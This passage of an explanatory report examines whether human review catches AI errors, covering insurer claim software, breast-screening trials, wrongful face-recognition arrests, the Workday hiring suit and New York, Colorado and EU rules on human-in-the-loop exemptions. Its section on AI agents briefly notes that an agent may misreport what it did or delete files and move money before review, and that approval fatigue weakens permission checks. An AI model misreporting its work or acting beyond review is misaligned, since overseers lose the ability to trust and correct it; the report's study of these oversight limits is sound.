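| 10 seconds | 28 | 15% | 680 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 60% | 320 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | 90% | 80 |

Cutting the number of missed errors from 320 to 80 takes about nine more full-time doctors. Better software may be a cheaper way to reduce them. If its error rate fell to 4% and the doctor still caught 60% of the errors in one-minute reviews, she would miss 160. She might catch a smaller share, though, because people find it hard to stay alert for mistakes they seldom see.

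The figure in the first row comes from ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which reported on internal records of the American health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One minute per request would have taken 5,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the journalists that it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 cases at once.

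Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx is not AI but a simple tool that matches treatment codes with diagnosis codes, that it speeds up payment for common and inexpensive tests, and that patients have already been treated by the time it is used. Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added little. But the figure does not show how many of the refusals were wrong. If the matching rules were sound, there may have been few errors to catch.

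In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, another American insurer, in Minnesota over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that the insurer used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for older patients. They also allege that the program has an error rate of 90%, on the grounds that patients who appealed against refusals won about nine times out of ten.

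Even if the plaintiffs' 90% figure is right for the refusals that patients appealed, it is not the error rate for all refusals. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are probably more likely to do so. Because so few patients appeal, nearly every wrong refusal also remains in place.

UnitedHealth says in its defence that nH Predict serves only as a guide, and that its medical staff make coverage decisions using the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The case then moved to evidence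 gathering. In the ruling, the judge made no finding about how often nH Predict is wrong or whether it replaced the doctors.

It is also unclear what a reviewer had time to check when police arrest someone after a mistaken face-recognition match, or when soldiers approve a target within seconds.

### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine every X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a procedure that uses AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures, according to HealthDay (2026).

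In the AI group, software first rated each X-ray for risk. One radiologist examined those rated low or intermediate risk, and two examined those rated high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44.2% less reading to do. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings because the first screening missed them or they had not yet developed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 80.5% of all cancers of both kinds, and ordinary screening 73.8%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to the medical reference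 service epocrates.

The improvement is real, but a little less simple than the percentages suggest. AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding the others early may still save lives, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer larger ones.

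The trial also did not measure how often radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion from the software. It compared whole screening procedures with and without AI, and found that the one with AI worked at least as well with much less labour. This is good evidence for using AI in breast screening, but weaker evidence that people catch AI's errors, because the software may have produced most of the gain by showing radiologists where to look.

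In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did AI alone. Medical trials of language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that reviews several of them, cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. By the paper's account, however, they did not do clearly better than the AI alone. In such cases an organisation can show that its staff and software perform well together without being able to show that the staff improve on the software's results.

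Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on the setting. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI points out something that a doctor can then look at. A radiologist can examine the marked spot on an X-ray and form her own view, but the call centre's manager has no such check on what an agent felt. Mistakes in breast screening also come to light eventually, because a missed cancer usually grows until somebody finds it, whereas a wrong anger score may never be discovered.

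### What helps reviewers

In principle, independent information helps reviewers most. Suppose that software misses 30% of cancers and a radiologist also misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. If she agrees with the software whenever it finds nothing, both miss 30%, and she catches none of the cancers the software missed. ScreenTrustCAD protected this independence by not showing radiologists the AI's result when they first read the X-rays. The EU's rule that people must check airline passenger matches by non-automated means has a similar effect.

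Reviewers who work independently take longer, because they cannot use the software's answer as a shortcut. Their independence also does not last once they see that answer. In the skin disease study, all the doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many still abandoned it when the AI's sources looked convincing.

Other software can provide a second opinion. In a later trial, 72 doctors with AI training received advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured light showing how reliable three language models from other developers rated its advice in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could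 plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method will fail when all the models make the same mistake, because the light will then be green beside a wrong answer.

AI errors can mislead even reviewers who have training, ample time or an explanation of the advice. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and more than twelve minutes per case, far more than reviewers in many workplaces get, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. They might have done even worse without the training, but the trial did not test this. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which deliberately biased advice made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures explained the advice.

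Giving reviewers feedback seems promising, but there is less direct evidence for it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the software's had been right. Those who said they relied on the software were no more likely to follow it than the others, so asking reviewers how carefully they check is not a reliable way to find out.

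An organisation can instead measure the detection rate by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such practical tests with checklists, which might cover only whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists take little effort, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight does not work. Practical tests need experts and have to be repeated when the software or the staff change, and for some decisions nobody can say what the right answer was.

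The AI Act makes it harder to assign responsibility for these problems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer's premises. For example, the company that sold the call centre its software does not decide how many alerts the manager has to check in a morning.

### Why general-purpose AI and agents are harder to check

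Most of these experiments had a correct answer that a reviewer could in theory find, but much of what general-purpose AI produces has no correct answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) develops this point with examples from policing. The developers of a narrow system, such as one that compares two faces, define in advance what a correct result is. They can then count its errors and check whether it makes more of them with some groups than with others. But a language model writes summaries and assessments, which can be misleading as a whole even if every sentence is true.

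Suppose a model condenses a 40-page witness statement into one page and leaves out that the witness was not wearing her glasses. A detective who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. To find it, she must read all 40 pages, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A reviewer who saves much time by relying on the summary will therefore catch very few errors of this kind.

Relins and Birks add that a model can generate fluent reasons for its output that only look like an explanation. They recommend that police stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is enough evidence that it is safe. They base this strong conclusion on the nature of the technology, without testing any reviewers. Their recommendation would also rule out uses where mistakes are easy to spot or do little harm.

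Review is harder still for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users have to follow an agent's plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The agent may also give a misleading account of what it did. Review may come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or transferred money.

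Agents often ask the user for permission before they act, but after dozens of harmless requests people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They also describe how experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed automated tests.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice people get for when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues suggest pausing at important steps, rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice at doing the work themselves. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence about agents comes from users' own reports, so it is not yet clear how well these measures work.

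Fewer errors can survive review even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a new model cuts the insurer's wrong refusals from 800 to 200 a month, but its reasoning is so persuasive that the doctor catches only 20% of them instead of 60%. The number of surviving errors falls from 320 to 160, which is better for the insurer's customers, but the doctor now corrects 40 mistakes instead of 480. The insurer would have a stronger case for using the software, but a weaker case that the doctor's review is an effective safeguard.

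### A reviewer who never misses an error

If a manager at the call centre discarded every false alert and kept only those about agents who were really angry, that would solve the problem that all these experiments measure. The employer would still be breaking the ban on reading workers' emotions, because the ban applies whether or not the readings are accurate.

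## Does a later human decision undo a fault in an earlier step?

A fair decision can make up for a biased or unfair earlier step, but only if the person making it does not rely on that step. Courts established this principle long before human review of AI systems. In American employment law, a neutral manager's decision does not automatically free an employer from liability if a biased supervisor's report led to it. Other courts have let a fair rehearing replace an unfair first hearing. The rehearings that worked were more independent than most reviews of AI output, which helps explain why these rulings seem to conflict.

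### The biased report and the neutral manager

Vincent Staub was a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois and a member of the US Army Reserve, whose training sometimes took him away from work. Two of his supervisors resented this. One gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The other later reported that he had ignored the warning. Linda Buck, the hospital's vice-president of human resources, was not hostile to reservists. She read his personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the warning because of his military service, but Buck never asked the supervisor about it.

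A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice (Employer Law Report, 2011). The US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the employee dismissed, and the act is a "proximate cause" of the dismissal, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to count. Lawyers call this the cat's paw doctrine, after a fable in which a monkey gets roasting chestnuts by persuading a cat to pull them out of a fire, and the cat burns its paws.

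The hospital argued that it should be protected because Buck had looked at the file herself. The court refused to make that a general rule, because an employer could then shield itself from its supervisors' bias just by having a separate official read the file and make the decision. An investigation does protect the employer if it leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But the report may remain a cause if the investigator considers it without finding that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it, as the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test* explains.

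If Buck had found that Staub had falsified his timesheets, and the hospital fired everyone who did so, she could have dismissed him even without the warning. If she had found only a colleague's complaint that he was hard to reach, she might not have dismissed him without the warning.

Justice Alito agreed that Staub should win but wanted a rule that protects employers who investigate independently, according to the law firm Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet*. His rule would give employers a clear reason to investigate. The majority's rule is harder to apply, but it fits cases in which an honest investigator starts from a false report and never discovers the error.

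### When a rehearing replaces the first hearing

In *Calvin v Carr* (1979), the stewards of the Australian Jockey Club disqualified a part-owner of a racehorse for a year after deciding that the horse had not run on its merits. He appealed to the club's committee, which held its own hearing and also ruled against him. He then argued in court that the stewards had treated him so unfairly that their decision was void, and that the appeal could not make it valid.

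The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New South Wales, disagreed. It asked whether the process as a whole had produced a fair result by fair methods, and held that it had. It also warned that some first hearings are so flagrantly unfair, and their consequences so severe, that even a perfect appeal can't correct them.

An English judge had taken a stricter view in *Leary v National Union of Vehicle Builders* (1971), a case about a trade union member. He held that, as a general rule, a fair appeal cannot cure an unfair trial, because someone entitled to a fair trial and a fair appeal should not have to settle for one of them. *Calvin v Carr* limited that rule without abolishing it. The Supreme Court of Canada had already accepted a cure in the case of a student refused a degree. It held that any unfairness in the university's lower committees did not matter, because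 the senate had the final say and heard him fairly.

To repair an earlier fault, the appeal body does have to decide the matter again. In 1988 Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer's internal appeal could not repair a defective disciplinary hearing if it only reviewed the first decision. The Court of Appeal relaxed this rule in 2006, holding that how thorough and open-minded the whole process was matters more than whether the employer calls its appeal a review or a rehearing.

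The European Court of Human Rights has a similar requirement. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal when someone's civil rights are at stake. Decisions by professional bodies and councils often fall short of this. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), which concerned two doctors facing discipline, the court held that this is acceptable if a judicial body with "full jurisdiction" can review the decision. Such a body can normally examine both the facts and the law, and can quash the decision.

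*Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006) shows why it matters whether a later reviewer can decide the facts afresh. A woman applied late for housing benefit, and a review board did not believe her explanation. The board included councillors from the council that would have to pay. The High Court could have quashed an irrational decision, but it could not hear her evidence and decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. The European court found a violation. It had been more lenient in *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning case in which an inspector had already established the facts through a fairly careful procedure and much of the dispute concerned planning policy.

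The same distinction would apply to an appeal against a decision made with AI. If the software has confused a claimant with someone else, an appeals officer who can check only whether staff followed the procedure will leave the mistake in place.

### What makes a second decision independent

No court has combined these rulings into a single test, but together they suggest four conditions for a later decision to cure an earlier fault:

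- The second decision-maker looks at the matter afresh, instead of asking whether the first decision was reasonable.
- She has evidence that does not come from the faulty step.
- She can reach any result, including the opposite one.
- She would have decided the same without the faulty input.

The last condition comes from the cat's paw cases and is the strictest. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun Buck's decision without the warning in the file. An organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions can test it by giving staff files that are identical except for their scores. Where that test is not possible, the first three conditions are the best available evidence.

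Reviewers need independent evidence, which is more than regulators usually ask for under Article 22 of the GDPR. A loan officer may have authority, training, time and the whole file, and so play a real part in the decision. But if the file contains a false fraud warning from the software and nothing that would expose it, she will still repeat the error. The EU court's requirement that people check airline passenger matches by non-automated means comes closer to what is needed.

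### When a face match is only a lead

American police forces often say that a face-recognition match is only a lead. The software compares a picture of the suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. A model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that this process does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for an arrest or a search warrant. An officer therefore needs additional evidence.

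The officer often shows a witness six photographs, including one of the person the software found. If the witness picks him, that may not be independent confirmation of the match. The software chose him because he resembles the culprit, and the witness may well pick him for the same reason.

Suppose police run 100 face-recognition searches. In 50 of them the best match is the culprit, and in the other 50 it is an innocent lookalike. Witnesses pick the culprit 70% of the time, which gives 35 correct identifications. If the innocent suspects had no particular resemblance to the culprit and witnesses picked them 10% of the time, there would also be five wrong identifications, or one in eight. But if witnesses pick the lookalikes 50% of the time, there are 25 wrong identifications, and about 42% of the people they identify are innocent. These percentages are invented, but the more an innocent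 suspect resembles the culprit, the weaker the witness's choice is as evidence. In a brief for the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (2024) similarly argues that a witness identification that rests solely on a face-recognition result is inherently suggestive.

In an earlier Detroit case, police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. Face recognition led them to Robert Williams, and they showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had not seen the theft, only the shop's video of it. She was free to choose another photograph or none, but she picked Williams's, relying on the same footage that the software had used. In January 2020 officers took Williams from his home in front of his family and held him overnight (Jones, 2026).

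Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and changing its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent, reliable evidence linking a matched person to the crime before they can hold a line-up. This line-up requirement is the most useful change, because a witness who picked the same person would otherwise seem to confirm the match independently. The city agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

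Rules of this kind work only if officers follow them. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective in the city of Florence who had arrested him for cheque fraud. According to the complaint, the detective's department allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The judge ruled that police may not arrest people "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from such claims, but he did not decide whether the detective is liable.

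A judge who approves a warrant is independent of the police and can refuse, but she usually sees only what the officer tells her. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a Florida man named Dillon alleges that an officer left out most of the evidence in his favour when applying for a warrant after a face match. According to the complaint, the picture used for the match was of low quality, and a search of number-plate records suggested that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was reportedly a regular at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, while Dillon lived in Fort Myers, at the other end of the state. If these allegations are true, the judge could have refused the warrant but lacked most of the evidence for doing so.

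More than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests, and some innocent people may never learn that software was involved. Correcting a mistake can take months. A Tennessee grandmother spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota after an alleged face match and is now suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

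### Recruiters and Workday's rankings

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

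Workday's reply is a version of the human-in-the-loop defence. A spokesperson told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its tools have "human oversight at their core" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed, for the time being, as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the claim would survive even if the software could not reject anyone by itself, because Mobley alleges that the software *participates* in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. Judge Lin also held that applicants who want a court to stop the practice need not show that they would have got the job, because their injury is the loss of an equal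 chance to compete for it. Applicants who want damages may have to show more.

That reasoning makes it much harder for a fair recruiter to cure a biased ranking. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and she has time to read only the 40 applications that the software ranks highest. She reads them with an open mind, has each person's CV and can hire any of them, so she may meet all the conditions for an independent decision about those 40. But nobody has made a second decision about the other 360. If the software wrongly ranked a qualified 58-year-old 250th, her fairness to the first 40 doesn't help him, because she never reads his application.

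Under the order, Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent if its software only applied criteria that the employer chose. The judge compared software used that way to a spreadsheet. The employer might still be liable.

The dispute has since moved from allegations to evidence. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately, according to the summary of its filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says there is no evidence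 that its AI scored most of those who joined. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This counts against the plaintiffs, but less than it might seem to, because most applications fail anyway. If the ranking halved an applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, he would get about two interviews from 50 applications without the ranking and about one from 50 with it, a difference he could hardly notice.

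The plaintiffs' evidence also has gaps. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates or how much recruiters rely on it.

### A sound decision after unlawful conduct

Even a second decision that meets every condition cures only the decision. It does not make lawful what someone did earlier.

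In American courts, finding useful evidence does not make an unlawful search of a home lawful. According to the ACLU of Ohio, Cleveland police concealed from the judge who issued a search warrant that they were relying on face recognition to identify a murder suspect, Mr Tolbert. They found evidence in his house, but the trial judge excluded it, and prosecutors appealed. Courts sometimes allow evidence from an unlawful search to support a conviction, for instance if police also obtained it from an independent source, but the search is still unlawful.

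A later human decision also doesn't undo a breach of the EU's ban on untargeted face scraping. Suppose a company scrapes millions of faces into a database and a detective searches it. The detective gets a suspect's name, sets the match aside, and finds the suspect's fingerprints on a broken window and stolen goods in his car. A court convicts the suspect after a fair trial. The conviction may be sound, but the company still broke the ban when it built the database.

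In the call centre, a director could discard an appraisal that relied on anger alerts and ask a manager who has never seen the alerts to write a new one from sales figures and customer complaints. The agent would then have a fair appraisal, but her employer would still have used AI to infer her emotions at work, which the AI Act forbids. To deal with that, the employer has to switch the system off, delete the data and perhaps compensate her.

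### Where the analogies fail

The cat's paw doctrine depends on the supervisor's motive, and software has no motives. The analogy works well when a person uses the software to discriminate, for example a manager who sets a filter to hide anyone who graduated before 1995 because he does not want older staff. When a model has picked up a bias from old hiring records without anyone intending it, American disparate impact law fits better, because it covers practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, whatever the motive. Mobley's age claim relies on disparate impact.

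*Calvin v Carr* depends partly on agreement. People who join a racing club accept its rules, including its appeals, so it's reasonable to judge the process as a whole. People who are arrested haven't agreed to the process in that way. European human rights law is also stricter about criminal trials than about professional discipline. Someone who faces a serious criminal charge is entitled to a fair court from the start, and a fair appeal does not normally make up for the lack of one.

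An appeal also begins with someone who knows about the first decision and argues against it. Calvin could tell the committee what the stewards had got wrong. An applicant whom the software ranked 250th doesn't know his rank, and the recruiter hears nothing from him. A reviewer of AI output usually has to think of the objections herself.

The stewards' unfairness affected a single inquiry, which one committee could rehear. A fault in widely used recruitment software can affect applicants at hundreds of employers at once. Rehearing one applicant's case helps that applicant, but the fault will affect the next one too unless somebody corrects it.

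## How is human review used to avoid regulation, and what counters it?

If a rule applies only when software makes the decision, a company can avoid it by adding a person who nominally decides. New York City's hiring law has this weakness because employers judge for themselves how much weight their software carries in hiring decisions. Colorado and the EU have chosen tests that depend more on what the software does, so adding a reviewer does less to help a company avoid the rules.

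### New York's threshold

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to select people for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 30% of men and 24% of women get an interview, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a lower ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

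New York City's AI hiring law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can meet this test under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds.

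An employer can stay below this threshold while the software still determines most of the result. Suppose the software and a recruiter each rate applicants out of ten, and the employer gives the two ratings equal weight. The software uses the whole scale, but the busy recruiter gives everyone a 7 or an 8. An applicant rated 9 by the software and 7 by the recruiter averages 8, while one rated 4 and 8 averages 6. The recruiter's ratings differ by at most one point, so she can never reverse a larger gap in the software's ratings. But because the two ratings formally have equal weight, the employer can say that the law does not apply.

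*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. To the researchers' knowledge, no product on the market fully replaced human decisions in hiring, so whether a tool was covered depended on the meaning of "substantially assist". An employer could need an audit for a model that another employer, buying it from the same vendor, could use without one.

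### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants about a tool, and that only 11 employers had published both.

These figures are good evidence that job seekers rarely find the information the law was meant to give them, but they do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some had no tool that the law covers, or no jobs in New York. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or put the audit where the students did not find it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

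Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The rate of compliance with this duty could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law applied to all 267, to 100%, if it applied only to those 14. The students could not narrow that range from what they could see on the websites.

The study also does not count how many employers avoided the law through human review. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but a firm could say so because it used no AI. Some companies told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion.

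At least some of the employers that published no audit were probably breaking the law. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Employers had a reason to withhold them, because a low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fines for a continuing violation were at most $547,500 a year. Of the 386 ratios that employers published, only nine were below 0.8.

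The city has done little to find out who is covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

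Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The review therefore tested employers that had accepted the law and left out those that claimed to be exempt. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it mostly waits for complaints and loses many of them. It agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools, which could show how much recruiters depend on a score. But it declined to look for violations that nobody has complained about, so it may rarely use these methods on a company that says its recruiters decide.

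### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, but a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one about a job, loan, home or public benefit. The output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, but it does not have to outweigh other factors. The bill would cover the New York employer with equal weights, because the software's ratings change who gets the job. It would also cover the lender whose loan officer almost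 always follows the credit score, even though that lender might escape California's privacy rules because she is well informed and free to ignore the score.

In Colorado, human review is mainly a duty companies have once the law applies. After a refusal, the company must explain the software's part in it within 30 days. The person can then ask for a meaningful human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

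An employer might still try to avoid the law by replacing its scores with written summaries of each CV, because the law exempts tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a human reviewer. A summary that opens with "five jobs in six years" may put a recruiter off as effectively as a low score. A tool loses the exemption if it produces a classification or "other inference" that materially influences the decision, but people can easily dispute whether a statement is a fact or an inference. Colorado's attorney general may adopt rules with examples and objective indicators of material influence, which would help.

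Enforcement may be a bigger weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. A company that wrongly claims an exemption may therefore lose little by waiting to be notified, unless the attorney general can show that it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### The EU's test of purpose

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists intended uses that make a system high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing whether someone can get public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, interpret this list, though the final wording may differ.

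In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission rejects the human-in-the-loop defence. All that matters is whether the system's intended purpose is on the list. A person who checks the output does not change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Commission adds that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. If providing oversight exempted a vendor from the high-risk rules, the vendor could avoid all its other duties by fulfilling this one.

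Article 6(3) of the Act nevertheless exempts some systems with a listed purpose, if they do not materially influence decisions. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves something a person has already finished, for instance by making a written decision clearer without changing its result.
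- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

Human involvement matters here only as evidence of what the system's task is. If officials assess every benefit claim from scratch and the software only finds the relevant law, the officials' work helps show that the software's task is preparatory. If the software recommends refusing a claim, its task is not preparatory, even if an official must approve each refusal. According to paragraph 71, a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.

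The condition on past decisions gives human review its largest role. A person must complete the assessment before the system compares it with earlier ones. Anyone who then reconsiders the assessment must look at the original evidence as well as the discrepancy the system found. This protects the person's independence better than the usual order, in which she starts from the software's answer.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. Most software that scores job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants therefore does not qualify, however much work the human reviewer does.

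The table compares how the three laws would treat hiring software. The last column assumes that courts follow the Commission's draft.

| What the software does | New York City | Colorado | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score alone decides who gets an interview | Covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Its score counts as much as a recruiter's rating | Not covered, if the stated weights are accepted | Covered if the score affects who is chosen | High-risk |
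| It summarises CVs for a recruiter | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless it draws inferences that materially influence the choice | High-risk if it evaluates the applicants |
| It sorts applications by the job applied for | Not covered | Not covered | Probably exempt |

### Splitting a system into harmless parts

A vendor might seek an exemption by splitting its product into several programs. One extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job advertisement, and a third ranks the results for a recruiter. The vendor could then describe each program as a small procedural step and say that only the recruiter evaluates candidates.

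Paragraph 75 of the draft treats such programs, and AI agents that work together through linked actions, as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Under paragraph 76, a component can be exempt if it is really separable and does not shape or feed the outputs that influence the decision. A program that converts scanned letters into text for an archive could qualify, unlike the program that extracts skills for the ranking.

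Providers in the EU, like employers in New York, decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but they must document their reasons before they sell the system and register it in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. They will therefore have a list of companies that claimed an exemption, which New York has never had. The list will still miss any provider that says its system has no high-risk purpose, because that provider doesn't have to register.

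### From high-risk systems to banned ones

The draft guidelines concern high-risk systems, so paragraph 70 does not directly interpret the bans in Article 5, but its reasoning carries over well to bans that depend on what a system does. The call centre's software is meant to infer agents' emotions, and that purpose stays the same when a manager checks the alerts. It would also be odd if her check could exempt the software from a ban on a practice that lawmakers considered worse, but not from the duties on high-risk systems.

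The reasoning is weaker for the bans on social scoring and crime prediction because their wording can make a human assessment relevant. A general statement about purpose cannot override that wording.

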